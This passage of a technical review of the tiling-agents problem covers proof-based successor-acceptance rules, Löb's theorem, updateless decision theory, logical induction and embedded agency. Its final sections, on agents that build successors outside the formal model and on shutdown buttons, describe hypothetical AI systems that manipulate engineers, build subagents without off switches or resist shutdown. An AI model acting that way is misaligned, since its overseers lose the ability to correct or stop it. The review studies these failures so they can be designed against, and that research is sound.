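Counter still refuses some winners. One is Hedger, a program that accepts no successors and answers yes to chocolate unless the oracle reports that PA is inconsistent. Hedger is a winner because PA is consistent. But PA can prove that Counter answers yes and can't prove that Hedger does, so Counter refuses Hedger. Counter⁺ accepts Hedger, so Counter's line can still reach it through Counter⁺.

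### Accepting only narrower successors

Wei Dai proposed another rule by email, which *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reports. Call the program Narrower:

- Always answer yes to chocolate.
- Accept Y if and only if PA proves that Y answers yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that Narrower accepts.

If PA is sound, every program in the line answers yes. Narrower accepts Y, so Y answers yes and Narrower also accepts whatever Y accepts. The same reasoning applies to any program Y accepts, and so on down the line. Narrower accepts its copy because the copy accepts exactly the same programs. Narrower avoids Presumer's problem because its condition doesn't assume that Narrower is good. The fact that Narrower accepts Y lets PA derive only that a certain proof exists.

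The theorem prover Milawa already uses a rule like this. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe it, users can replace Milawa's entire proof checker if they prove that the old checker could prove everything the new one can. Fallenstein and Kumar would rather require a proof that the new checker is sound, which would allow the new checker to prove more than the old one.

The post leaves the relation between Counter and Narrower as an exercise. Its author mentions having found a program that Counter accepts and Narrower refuses, but doesn't give it. One such program, which we can call Backer, answers yes to chocolate, accepts Hedger if and only if the oracle reports that PA is consistent, and accepts no other program. PA proves that Backer is a winner, because whenever Backer accepts Hedger, PA is consistent and Hedger answers yes. Counter therefore accepts Backer, and so does Prover.

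Narrower refuses Backer. Narrower could accept it only if PA proved that if PA is consistent, Narrower accepts Hedger. Narrower accepts Hedger only if PA proves that Hedger answers yes, which amounts to PA proving its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do that only if it is inconsistent. So PA would have to prove that if it is consistent, it is inconsistent, which a sound theory doesn't prove.

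Narrower refuses Counter because Counter accepts Backer and Narrower doesn't. Counter accepts Narrower, by the same Löbian argument as for Counter₂. Counter also accepts everything that Narrower accepts, so it is strictly more general than Narrower.

The example also shows a drawback of Narrower's rule. In any line of successors that starts from Narrower, the set of acceptable successors can shrink but never grow. A version of Narrower that uses PA⁺ would accept Hedger, so Narrower refuses that version, even though it is a winner. An agent that follows this rule can't become better at recognising good successors, though it can become faster at finding proofs.

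### A new proof at every handover

*Working through a small tiling result* changes the definition of a good program instead of the comparison. Call the new property *certified*:

> X is certified if and only if X answers yes to chocolate and, for every successor Y that X accepts, PA proves that Y is certified.

The program, Certifier, answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y is certified. PA can prove from Certifier's source code alone that Certifier is certified, since it accepts nothing without the required proof. Certifier therefore accepts its copy. PA never has to prove that its own theorems are true. The post describes the change as proving that a safety proof will exist whenever a new successor comes along, instead of proving all future successors safe in advance.

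The designers rely on PA's soundness only to argue that a certified program is a winner. Such a program answers yes. If it accepts Y, PA proves that Y is certified, so Y is certified if PA is sound. By induction, every program in the chain answers yes.

The definition is circular, but it has only one solution, which is why a commenter withdrew the objection that it has many. Suppose two properties, C₁ and C₂, both satisfy the definition of "certified":

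1. Assume that PA proves that C₁ and C₂ apply to the same programs.
2. Then for every Y, PA proves that Y has C₁ exactly when it proves that Y has C₂.
3. The definition mentions the property only after the words "PA proves", so its right-hand side gives the same result for both. C₁ and C₂ therefore apply to the same programs.
4. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that C₁ and C₂ apply to the same programs without the assumption.

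Will Sawin proved a general version of this in December 2013, with contributions from Fallenstein. Stiennon wrote up the proof in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. It covers families of theories whose axioms mention what the theories in the family prove. The proof shows that any two families satisfying the same equations are provably equivalent, even if the references never reach a starting point.

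A set of equations can have a unique solution that is still a bad one. Stiennon considers a series in which each theory is PA plus the soundness of the next, with no further condition. The equations hold if every theory in the series is inconsistent, so this is the only solution. Fallenstein's sequence avoids this because PA can't prove that the condition about ZFC holds for all n at once, and so can't prove that a family of inconsistent theories satisfies the equations.

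For Copier, "certified" means that PA proves Copier is certified. This is Henkin's sentence again, so by Löb's theorem Copier is certified, which is the right answer for chocolate. But if a program counts as certified when it presses the button or PA proves that its successor is certified, then Postponer is wrongly certified for the same reason, although nobody presses the button. Certifier's method therefore suits only safety properties.

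PA proves that Certifier and Narrower accept exactly the same programs. Certifier accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y answers yes and that every program Y accepts is provably certified. Being provably certified is the same as being accepted by Certifier, so Certifier accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y answers yes and accepts only programs that Certifier accepts, which is Wei Dai's rule. Certifier's own choices appear in this rule only inside "PA proves", so the uniqueness argument applies.

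Certifier therefore refuses Backer and Counter. It also refuses Prover, because Prover accepts Backer. *Working through a small tiling result* sketches a proof that Certifier accepts Prover and everything Prover accepts. The sketch works for programs that accept a successor only after finding a proof, because PA can then confirm each acceptance. Backer accepts Hedger because no proof exists, and PA can't confirm that none exists.

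The post gives an example of a program that would also be safe but that Certifier wrongly refuses. The program accepts Y when PA proves that PA proves that Y is certified. Certifier refuses it because PA can't prove that whatever it proves to be provable is provable. The post concludes that the rule is brittle. The rule works because the successor happens to search for proofs in the same way as its parent, and it doesn't give the agent a general ability to trust its theory.

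### Changing the logic

Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* adds to PA a notion weaker than truth. A statement is *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse, because a general rule allowing the reverse step would guarantee all justifications at once, including any that depend on the rule. He also gives up the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) for statements about assertibility, because it would lead to a contradiction.

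The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't trigger Löb's theorem, because the system can't then derive that they are true. Weaver then lets an agent act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. If the agent knows that a proof of A exists, say because its assistant has found one, it can therefore act without checking the proof line by line. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on for any finite number of repetitions.

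For agents that build other agents, Weaver puts the repetitions to work. He adds symbols κ₁, κ₂ and so on, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on without end. Agent i acts only if it can prove that the action makes its goal assertible κᵢ times over. The first agent can then justify building the second:

1. The second agent will act only on a proof that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over.
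2. All theorems are assertible, so it is assertible that the second agent's action will have this effect.
3. The first agent knows that the second will take some action. If it builds the second agent, the goal is therefore assertible κ₂ + 1 times over, which is κ₁, as its own rule requires.

No ordinary numbers satisfy all the equations, because they would have to decrease forever. Any finite set of the equations has a solution, so adding them all to the system creates no contradiction. Weaver admits that the result is nonstandard and doubts that the problem has a standard solution. He also assumes, without proof, that his earlier theorems carry over to the larger system.

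The nonstandard numbers weaken the guarantee. Weaver's theorem rules out false statements that are assertible any ordinary number of times over, but κ₁ is larger than every ordinary number. In the button problem, the argument for building the second agent works whatever the second agent does, as long as it does something. The second agent could build a third, the third a fourth, and so on, each with a valid licence, and none of them would press the button.

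*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drops □A → □□A, a principle used in the proof of Löb's theorem. For knowledge, it means that an agent that knows A also knows that it knows A. Without this principle, Löb's theorem no longer follows, and the paper gives a small model in which the theorem fails. The paper's two logics replace the principle with weaker conditions. In one, an agent believes A only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows A, and in the other, only if its knowledge doesn't rule this out.

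An agent that relies on formal proofs can't use this repair, because □A → □□A is a theorem about proofs in PA, not an optional assumption. Both logics also assume that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem, and these two assumptions can lead to a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know L. But that is what L states, so L is a theorem and the agent knows it. This contradiction is a form of the knower paradox, and it doesn't use □A → □□A. The paper maintains that a realistic agent can form self-referential sentences, but its logics are inconsistent for any agent that can form L.

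### The rules on the same proposals

The table shows which proposals each rule accepts. "Rewritten version" means the same rule and theory with a faster proof search. "Stronger theory" means the same rule with an added axiom stating that the old theory is consistent. An asterisk marks an answer that follows from the rule but that its authors do not give. The entries for losers assume that the theory in question is sound. The table omits Weaver's rule, because his theorem doesn't establish whether the rule rejects losers, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, which proposes no rule for accepting successors.

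| Rule | Exact copy | Rewritten version | Every program that PA proves a winner | Stronger theory | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | No | No | Yes | No* | No |
| Descending theories, at T₇ | No, but accepts the version with T₆ | No* | Yes* | No* | No |
| Fallenstein's sequence, at Tₙ | No*, but accepts the version with Tₙ₊₁ | No* | Yes* | No* | No |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | No* |
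| Counter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | No |
| Narrower | Yes* | Yes* | No*, refuses Backer | No* | No* |
| Certifier | Yes | Yes | No*, refuses Backer | No* | No |

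## Criteria based on expected utility

All these rules require a proof about the successor, but an agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need one. It creates a successor if it expects this to lead to better results than anything else it could do. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from approving a copy of itself, but it can approve a bad successor if its beliefs or its goal are wrong.

### Löb's theorem and probability

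*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, March 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Let □A mean "the agent gives A a probability of at least 90%". The proof of Löb's theorem relies on □A implying □□A. Under the reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues, this holds only with some slack, because an agent that gives A exactly 90% can't be certain that it gives A at least 90%. The self-referential sentence in Löb's proof refers to one exact threshold, so the proof fails however small the slack is.

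The theorem itself fails too. Suppose an agent satisfies the reflection principle and knows that Refuser is a loser. It gives "Refuser is a winner" a probability of 0, so it is certain that this probability is below 90%. It is therefore also certain of the statement "if I give this claim a probability of at least 90%, the claim is true", because the statement's condition is false. Prover needed this kind of statement about Refuser and could not get it. The probabilistic agent can accept it and still give Refuser no chance of being a winner.

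Armstrong showed that one obstacle was gone, but not that any probabilistic agent tiles. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for people to work on tiling, Demski explains why he nevertheless lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He considers expected utility a better description of what agents do, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof that each action is safe. Those proofs would rest on assumptions, so he also wants to check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

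### Trust as the absence of a wish to modify

Demski and his coauthors define trust between two agents, or between one agent at two different times. The *trustor* trusts the *trustee* if, given the chance to modify the trustee, it does not prefer to do so. Trust is always relative to a stated set of modifications. For example, an agent might want to speed up its later self's search routine but not want to change how that self answers the chocolate question.

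A set of properties then tiles if the agent at earlier times trusts itself at later times, relative to modifications that could remove those properties. This definition reverses the burden of proof, because an agent stays as it is unless a change looks better. Prover refuses a successor until it has a proof in the successor's favour, which it cannot get even for its own copy.

The definition also covers a person deciding whether to leave an AI system alone, and an AI system deciding whether to interfere when a person tries to shut it down. The theorems concern the simpler case of an agent and its own later decisions.

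### Updateless decision theory

Many agents would want to modify themselves even if they reasoned perfectly. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. After heads, an agent that considers only what can still happen refuses to pay. Before the flip, however, being an agent that pays is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45, so the agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

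Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT), proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays. UDT is therefore a natural candidate for tiling, but Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that he knew of no tiling theorem for it.

A *policy* π gives an action π(o) for every observation o, where the agent's memories count as part of the observation. A single pair of an observation and an action is a *policy-point*. Let E(u | π(o) = a) be the utility the agent expects, according to its initial beliefs, if it responds to o with a. There are two versions of UDT:

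- *UDT 1.0* chooses one policy-point at a time. When it observes o, it takes the action a with the highest E(u | π(o) = a).
- *UDT 1.1* chooses the whole policy at once, taking the one with the highest expected utility.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can disagree when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 presses green twice. UDT 1.0 predicts its other choice, and presses green only if it thinks that choice has more than a one-in-three chance of being green.

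### Theorems 1 and 2

Demski and his coauthors give every self-modifying action a look-alike that has the same outward effects but changes nothing in the agent. For a robot that modifies its circuits with a soldering iron, the look-alike is pretending to solder. The *effective policy* eff(π) describes how an agent with policy π behaves once all its modifications have taken effect. It is the same as π, except that each modification is replaced with its look-alike and each modified response with the new response.

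Theorem 1 says that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. It assumes *Policy Fairness*, which means that only effective behaviour matters:

> If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility.

Under Policy Fairness, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because an unfair environment could punish agents that stay the same. The one-step proof is that for any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) behaves the same way without modifying anything, so by Policy Fairness it is just as good.

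This proof involves very little trust, because UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one calculation and no earlier decision has to rely on a later one. A realistic agent has to do new thinking at each decision, and the Vingean principle requires it to trust the results without knowing them in advance. UDT 1.0 is closer to a realistic agent because it chooses each action while uncertain about the others.

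Theorem 2 says that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, provided that Policy Fairness and *Policy Coordination* hold. Let π* be the agent's actual policy:

> If a policy π is at least as good as π* overall, then E(u | π*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E(u | π*(o) = π*(o)) for every o.

If another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers the action alone. The two-button example violates this condition for an agent that expects to press red, because pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green once looks worse than pressing red.

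1. Suppose that at some observation o, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every other kind. UDT 1.0 then takes it.
2. By Policy Fairness, eff(π*) is exactly as good as π*.
3. By Policy Coordination, the action that eff(π*) takes at o looks at least as good as the self-modifying one.
4. But that action modifies nothing, which contradicts step 1.

The paper describes this result as unsatisfactory too. The agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that good policies look good when judged one action at a time, not because the agent has reasoned about how it makes decisions.

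### Theorem 3

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from assumptions about what the agent knows of its own decision procedure. Consider a robot that makes one decision in the morning and one in the evening. In the morning it can charge its battery or idle, and in the evening it can press a button or skip it. It expects these utilities:

| Morning action | Press in the evening | Skip in the evening |
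|---|---|---|
| Charge | 10 | 4 |
| Idle | 6 | 2 |

The robot can also modify itself in the morning. The skip-lock modification looks like idling from outside and forces the robot to skip in the evening. The press-lock modification looks like charging and forces it to press.

Let V(a) be the expected utility of taking a in the morning, and V(a, b) the expected utility of taking a in the morning and b in the evening. In what follows, a ranges over the morning actions that modify nothing, and b over all evening actions. For a modification m, let m̂ be its look-alike and b_m the evening action that it forces. Two descriptions of the evening action also matter:

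- B is the action that UDT 1.0 selects in the evening, namely the b with the highest expected utility when the robot considers the evening alone.
- J is the evening half of the best pair, namely the b with the highest value of max_a V(a, b).

In the morning, the robot can reason about "whichever action B turns out to be" without knowing whether that is Press or Skip. The theorem has five assumptions:

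- *Limited Self-Modification.* Each m changes exactly one policy-point, at an observation other than the one at which the agent takes m, and b_m is not itself a modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* V(m) = V(m̂, b_m). Forcing an action is worth the same as taking the look-alike now and the same action freely later.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* max_a V(a, J) ≥ max_b max_a V(a, b). The agent expects at least as much from "the evening half of the best pair" as it would if it knew which action that was.
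- *Action Coordination.* p(B = J) = 1, where p is the agent's probability. The agent is certain that the best evening action considered alone also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* p(π(o′) = B) = 1, where o′ is the evening observation. The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0.

The proof goes step by step from the value of a modification to the value of the best action that modifies nothing. The last column gives the numbers for Skip-lock, assuming that the robot knows it will press in the evening.

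| Line of the proof | Reason | Skip-lock |
|---|---|---|
| V(m) = V(m̂, b_m) | Fine-Grained Fairness | 2 |
| ≤ max_a V(a, b_m) | m̂ is one of the actions a | 4 |
| ≤ max_b max_a V(a, b) | b_m is one of the actions b | 10 |
| ≤ max_a V(a, J) | Faith in Joint Argmax | 10 |
| = max_a V(a, B) | Action Coordination | 10 |
| = max_a V(a) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | 10 |

Skip-lock has a value of 2 and charging has a value of 10, so the robot ranks Skip-lock below charging. Limited Self-Modification does not have a separate line, but it is needed for b_m to be a single action.

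Without Action Coordination, an agent may modify itself to get a better outcome. In the two-button example, an agent that expects to press red both times gets $5, but it would get $10 if it could press green now and force itself to press green again.

An appendix proves a variant whose coordination assumption is instead that the best action at one observation stays the best whatever the agent does at the other. This assumption is easy to violate. For example, if pressing the button did harm whenever the battery was flat, the best evening action would depend on what the robot did in the morning. The main version still applies in this case as long as the robot expects to charge.

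### Knowing the value of an unknown action

Faith in Joint Argmax is hard for a limited reasoner to satisfy. Suppose the robot can estimate the value of each pair of actions but is not sure which evening action its later calculation will select. It is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 and that B and J are the same action, but it gives only an 80% chance that this action is Press. Charging is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Press-lock is still worth 10, so the robot's uncertainty about its later calculation leads it to modify itself.

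To rule this out, the robot has to expect at least 10 from its evening choice before it knows what the choice will be. Demski and his coauthors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't have to predict the action, but it has to estimate the action's value as well as if it could.

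The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, because in the morning it reasons about what it will expect in the evening. The paper suggests Christiano and colleagues' probabilistic logic as a consistent framework for this, but no agent could compute the logic's probabilities.

Fine-Grained Fairness is another strong assumption, because two options can differ in expected utility even if the agent's behaviour is the same. An agent that learns what it will do also learns something about similar agents elsewhere. Binding its later self today is evidence about what other young agents do, while the later self freely making the same choice in a thousand years is evidence about other old and powerful agents.

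### Which modifications the theorem covers

Theorem 3 rules out a strict preference for self-modification but allows ties. Even when the robot is certain that it will press in the evening, Press-lock is worth 10, the same as charging. That tie is harmless because Press-lock doesn't change what the robot does. But if an agent's utility doesn't depend on how it answers the chocolate question, a modification that changes its answer from yes to no also ties with leaving the answer alone. Designers who want the yes to last have to put it in the utility function or add a rule that breaks ties against modification.

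The proof does not depend on what the utility function rewards, so tiling preserves a bad goal as well as a good one, as it does in proof-based designs. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers could conceivably solve the remaining problems about agents with limited computing power and still learn little about when people can trust AI systems, because those results mainly concern agents whose values are already fixed.

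Even with the right goal, the agent relies on its own beliefs. A sound theory never proves that Refuser is a winner, but the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that is confidently wrong about what a modification will do. UDT depends especially on the agent's initial beliefs. *Coherent Care*, a 2026 essay that Demski wrote while preparing his next tiling theorem, counts this dependence as a real drawback of UDT. Someone has to supply those beliefs, and it is unclear, for example, which mathematical truths they should include.

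The theorem's most serious restriction is that each modification may change only one policy-point. In the chocolate problem, an agent that hands over to Y replaces its answer to the chocolate question and its verdicts on infinitely many programs all at once, so the theorem does not apply. It also does not apply to an agent that forces a later self to modify itself in turn. It therefore does not cover the sequences of successors that the proof-based rules were designed for.

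If a modification can change even two policy-points, the conclusion is false unless another assumption is strengthened. Suppose an agent presses a green or red button three times. It gets $10 if all three presses are green, $5 if all are red and nothing otherwise, and it is certain that it will press red each time. For any two presses, red is the best choice given that the third is red, so Action Coordination holds. Changing one later press to green gains nothing. But if the agent could press green now and force both later presses to be green, it would get $10 instead of $5. A theorem for larger modifications therefore has to assume coordination among more than two decisions.

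Demski and his coauthors think they can relax the restriction considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent never finishes seeing the consequences of a modification that changes it forever, so it cannot learn how good such modifications are. Demski and his coauthors also assume that modifications always work. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), a follow-up paper drops this assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

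### Reasoners whose mathematical beliefs improve

The robot's doubt about its own evening calculation is an example of logical uncertainty, which Demski prefers to call *computational uncertainty*. *Seeking Collaborators* explains why reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, cannot substitute for a solution. They make it easy for an agent to trust its successor by letting it foresee the output of any computation, including the successor's.

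Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more realistic model, *logical induction*, in 2016. A *logical inductor* works like a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical claim on a growing list, and that price is its probability that the claim is true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor can therefore make mistakes, but it eventually stops making those that such a trader could easily exploit.

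UDT is hard to combine with logical induction because UDT acts on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then. The agent should use what it works out later unless it has a good reason not to. Demski and his coauthors illustrate this with a version of Omega's game in which the coin is biased, all biases are equally likely, and you can watch some practice flips first. If Omega predicts what you would do after those same practice flips, you should use them too and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay as if the coin were fair.

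Extending this to computational uncertainty requires defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns something only by thinking. The paper proposes using the agent's complete list of beliefs. But a sentence stating all those beliefs is longer than any to which the inductor has yet assigned a probability. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat found a way to assign probabilities to such sentences so that each change of mind looks like an ordinary update on new evidence. The paper conjectures that a few more conditions would yield a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0, but does not prove one.

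### Copying a rival's next move

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post from 2018 or earlier, tries to show that an expected utility maximiser will always choose another one as its successor. Its agent outputs an action and a program that will act next, so it can replace itself completely. In this respect, the post covers more successors than Theorem 3. Its argument rests on four assumptions:

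- If the agent is in fact going to take action 4, it expects the same utility from "I take some action" as from "I take action 4".
- The environment is fair. Learning that the agent itself chose an action and a successor is no worse news than learning that another program made the same choice.
- The agent can work out what a rival program would do next.
- The agent trusts its future expectations, even given further facts.

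The first assumption excludes agents that evaluate each action as if nothing else depended on the choice. In a coin-matching game against a perfect predictor, such an agent might give itself a 50% chance of winning with either heads or tails, even though it also expects to lose whichever it picks.

The post illustrates the third assumption with an environment that rewards an agent for doing the hamster dance. The agent isn't sure of the steps, but another program can do them. If the agent can't predict that program's next move, it may want to turn into the program. If it can, it can copy the move without modifying itself. Together with the other assumptions, this ability to predict means that the agent has no reason to turn into any other program.

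Assuming that the agent can work out a rival's next move is weaker than assuming that it can predict everything a successor will do, but it still conflicts with the Vingean principle at each step. The rivals most worth becoming may be those whose next move the agent cannot work out.

The post calls the fourth assumption "emphatically false in general", but its author hoped that logical inductors satisfy it for facts they have settled by the relevant time. A commenter objected that even in the limit, a logical inductor does not become certain of every true sentence, since some are undecidable. The author replied that the proof needs only facts that the agent settles the same day, but later expressed less confidence that the assumption holds for all conditions.

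An agent that never tries an action cannot reliably predict what the action would lead to. But if the agent explores by sometimes acting at random, it no longer always takes the action it considers best, and the proof fails. The proof also needs exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit, and the author did not know how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox.

### Errors that vanish on average

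*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed web draft written after September 2025, tries to remove the need for exact knowledge from Theorem 3. It first lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by an amount ε. The proof uses that assumption only once, so the error carries through without growing:

> V(m) ≤ max_a V(a) + ε

The robot that gave Press an 80% chance had an error of 1.2. Press-lock was worth 10 and charging was worth 8.8, so the robot preferred modification by 1.2, the most the bound allows.

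The draft then has the agent face the same pair of decisions over and over. The agent learns by a method from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. Hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. The agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that promises more than it currently expects, until the record shows that the promise fails. If ε_t is the error in round t, the draft claims that the average over the first T rounds goes to zero:

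> (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) / T → 0

The draft makes a similar claim about errors in the other steps. The agent's average preference for modification then goes to zero too. According to the draft, every term in the final bound is one of the agent's own estimates or probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to assume separately that it is trustworthy.

An average error that shrinks to zero is a weak guarantee against a change that the agent can't undo. The bound alone would permit an error of 1.2 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Over the first 1,024 rounds, those 11 errors average about 0.013 per round, and the average keeps falling. But in each of those 11 rounds the agent might strictly prefer to modify itself, and acting on that preference once would be enough to make the change permanent. A safety criterion needs to limit the total number of such rounds, or the chance that one ever occurs.

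The draft also needs conditions on how the two decisions interact. One version assumes that a single morning action is best whatever happens in the evening, and that the probability of each evening action does not depend on the morning. A second version drops the assumption about probabilities, but may leave the agent with a policy that is best only among the policies that meet a condition the agent can check. A third drops both assumptions by having the agent commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, at a frequency that falls to zero. For instance, the robot can learn what Press-lock is worth by charging and then choosing to press, without changing its code.

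This does not help an agent that acts only once. It also assumes that each pair of actions has the same average reward in every round, so no experiment can do lasting damage. If one of the actions could destroy the robot, trying every action would not be a safe way to earn trust.

The draft keeps the limit of one policy-point per modification, and its agent keeps the same logical inductor afterwards. A successor with its own inductor would have its own beliefs, and the draft leaves open how the parent should value what that successor does. Demski is now working on a similar question, which is when one logical inductor should trust another. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a research training programme, outlines a project in which the first inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the second represents progress in AI.

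## Successors that the formal model leaves out

In the chocolate problem, a program can create a successor only by answering yes when someone proposes one. Suppose we add a third question: "Shall I run this program on another computer?" The definition of a winner doesn't mention this question, so Prover would still be a winner if it said yes to running Refuser. The designers could fix this by counting a yes to the third question as acceptance. But an agent with a robot arm or an email account has many other ways to create a new agent, and a criterion covers only those that its model treats as creating a successor.

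### Where three models draw the line

Demski and his coauthors fix a list of the agent's actions in advance, label some of them as self-modifying, and specify which responses each labelled action changes (only one in Theorem 3). The only preferences that their tiling theorems rule out are those for labelled actions. A robot that builds a second robot from spare parts changes none of its own responses, so this action has no label, and the theorems don't rule out the robot preferring it to every other action.

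The list also does not easily cover changes made through people, although, according to the paper's introduction, an AI system could lose its safeguards by manipulating humans. If the robot persuades an engineer to rewire it, the designers could label the persuasion as self-modifying, but it would then need a look-alike that changes nothing in the robot, as pretending to solder does. Persuasion has none, because the engineer does the rewiring. According to a footnote, a more realistic treatment would work out what each action modifies from an understanding of its consequences.

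In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove the separation between agent and environment in two steps. First, they let the environment change the agent. At each moment the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy the agent will have, which may be different. People who update the agent's code are part of the environment, so the agent can in principle predict their updates. A Gödel machine can't predict such updates, according to Orseau and Ring, although its designers could add a protocol for outsiders to submit new code with a proof.

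In the second step, the environment also carries out the agent's computations, so the agent is simply a part of the world. The value of a sequence of policies is then:

> V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible next policy πₜ. ρ is the probability that the environment produces that policy, u is the utility, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The designers choose the first policy, which can't exceed a fixed length, and every later policy comes from ρ. The formula does not distinguish between a rewrite by the agent, an update by an engineer and a hardware fault.

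The formula can still leave out a second robot, depending on what πₜ describes. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of πₜ as a window onto the part of the environment that determines the agent's score. In one of their examples, the world is a grid of cells and the agent scores 1 for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. A machine outside the window affects this agent's score only if it affects the heart. The window can be widened to the whole environment, but then the formula doesn't specify which part of it is a successor. Orseau and Ring leave open where an agent ends and its environment begins.

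Their model also has no acceptance step. It ranks initial policies by their expected consequences, including the consequences of every later agent. This usefully defines what designers want, but applying it directly would require the kind of forecast that the Vingean principle rules out.

Fallenstein and Soares start from this model but keep a boundary between agent and environment, and allow for its failure. After the agent takes action a, there is a probability P′(∗) that its behaviour no longer consists of making an observation and choosing an action. EU′∗ is the expected utility in that case. With this term included, the first of the three conditions for approving a successor is:

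> EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, succ(o′))

The sum covers a successor that keeps observing and acting in the usual way. EU′∗ is a single value for every kind of breakdown, including, for example, a successor spread over so many computers that no single program plays the agent's role. That value can determine whether the agent approves a rewrite. Suppose the agent's default is worth 0.75, the boundary has a 10% chance of breaking down, and the successor's default is worth 0.8 if the boundary holds. The total is 0.72 if EU′∗ is 0, which fails the second condition, but 0.77 if EU′∗ is 0.5, which meets it. The value of EU′∗ has to come from the agent's axioms, and trusting the successor's proofs doesn't help to establish it.

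A separate robot doesn't have to break the boundary, since the original agent can go on observing and acting while the robot works elsewhere. The robot's effects count towards the expected utilities, so the agent can't ignore them. But the argument that lets the agent trust a successor without predicting its actions covers only the program that takes the agent's place, so the agent would need another argument for the robot.

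An agent might also create another agent just by thinking. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes an agent called Emmy who is part of the world she reasons about. As she reasons, she has to avoid creating intelligent subsystems, or else keep them weak, contained or aligned with her goals. For example, a search for good plans might run candidate programs to see how well they plan, and one of those programs might pursue its own goal. Nobody has proposed that program as a successor, so no criterion applies to it. The suggester-verifier design handles this only if the proposal the suggester returns is its only way to affect the world, because the verifier checks nothing else.

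### Passing on the off switch

An agent with a working off switch can defeat its purpose by building a machine without one. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They add that a corrigible agent should create new agents only if those agents are also corrigible. This condition is recursive, so it also applies to any agents that the new agents create.

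They study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and look for a utility function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal, U_N.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) lists five criteria for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown, and says that no known function meets all five. The paper considers penalising the agent for building machines without shutdown buttons, but rejects such penalties because the agent would still want the forbidden result and would look for something that the penalty's definition missed. That could be a machine that does a successor's work without counting as an agent.

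In their model, the agent takes one action, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. If they haven't, its utility is U_N. If they have, it gets a fixed reward for shutting down and less for doing anything else. The size of the reward matters, as these invented numbers show:

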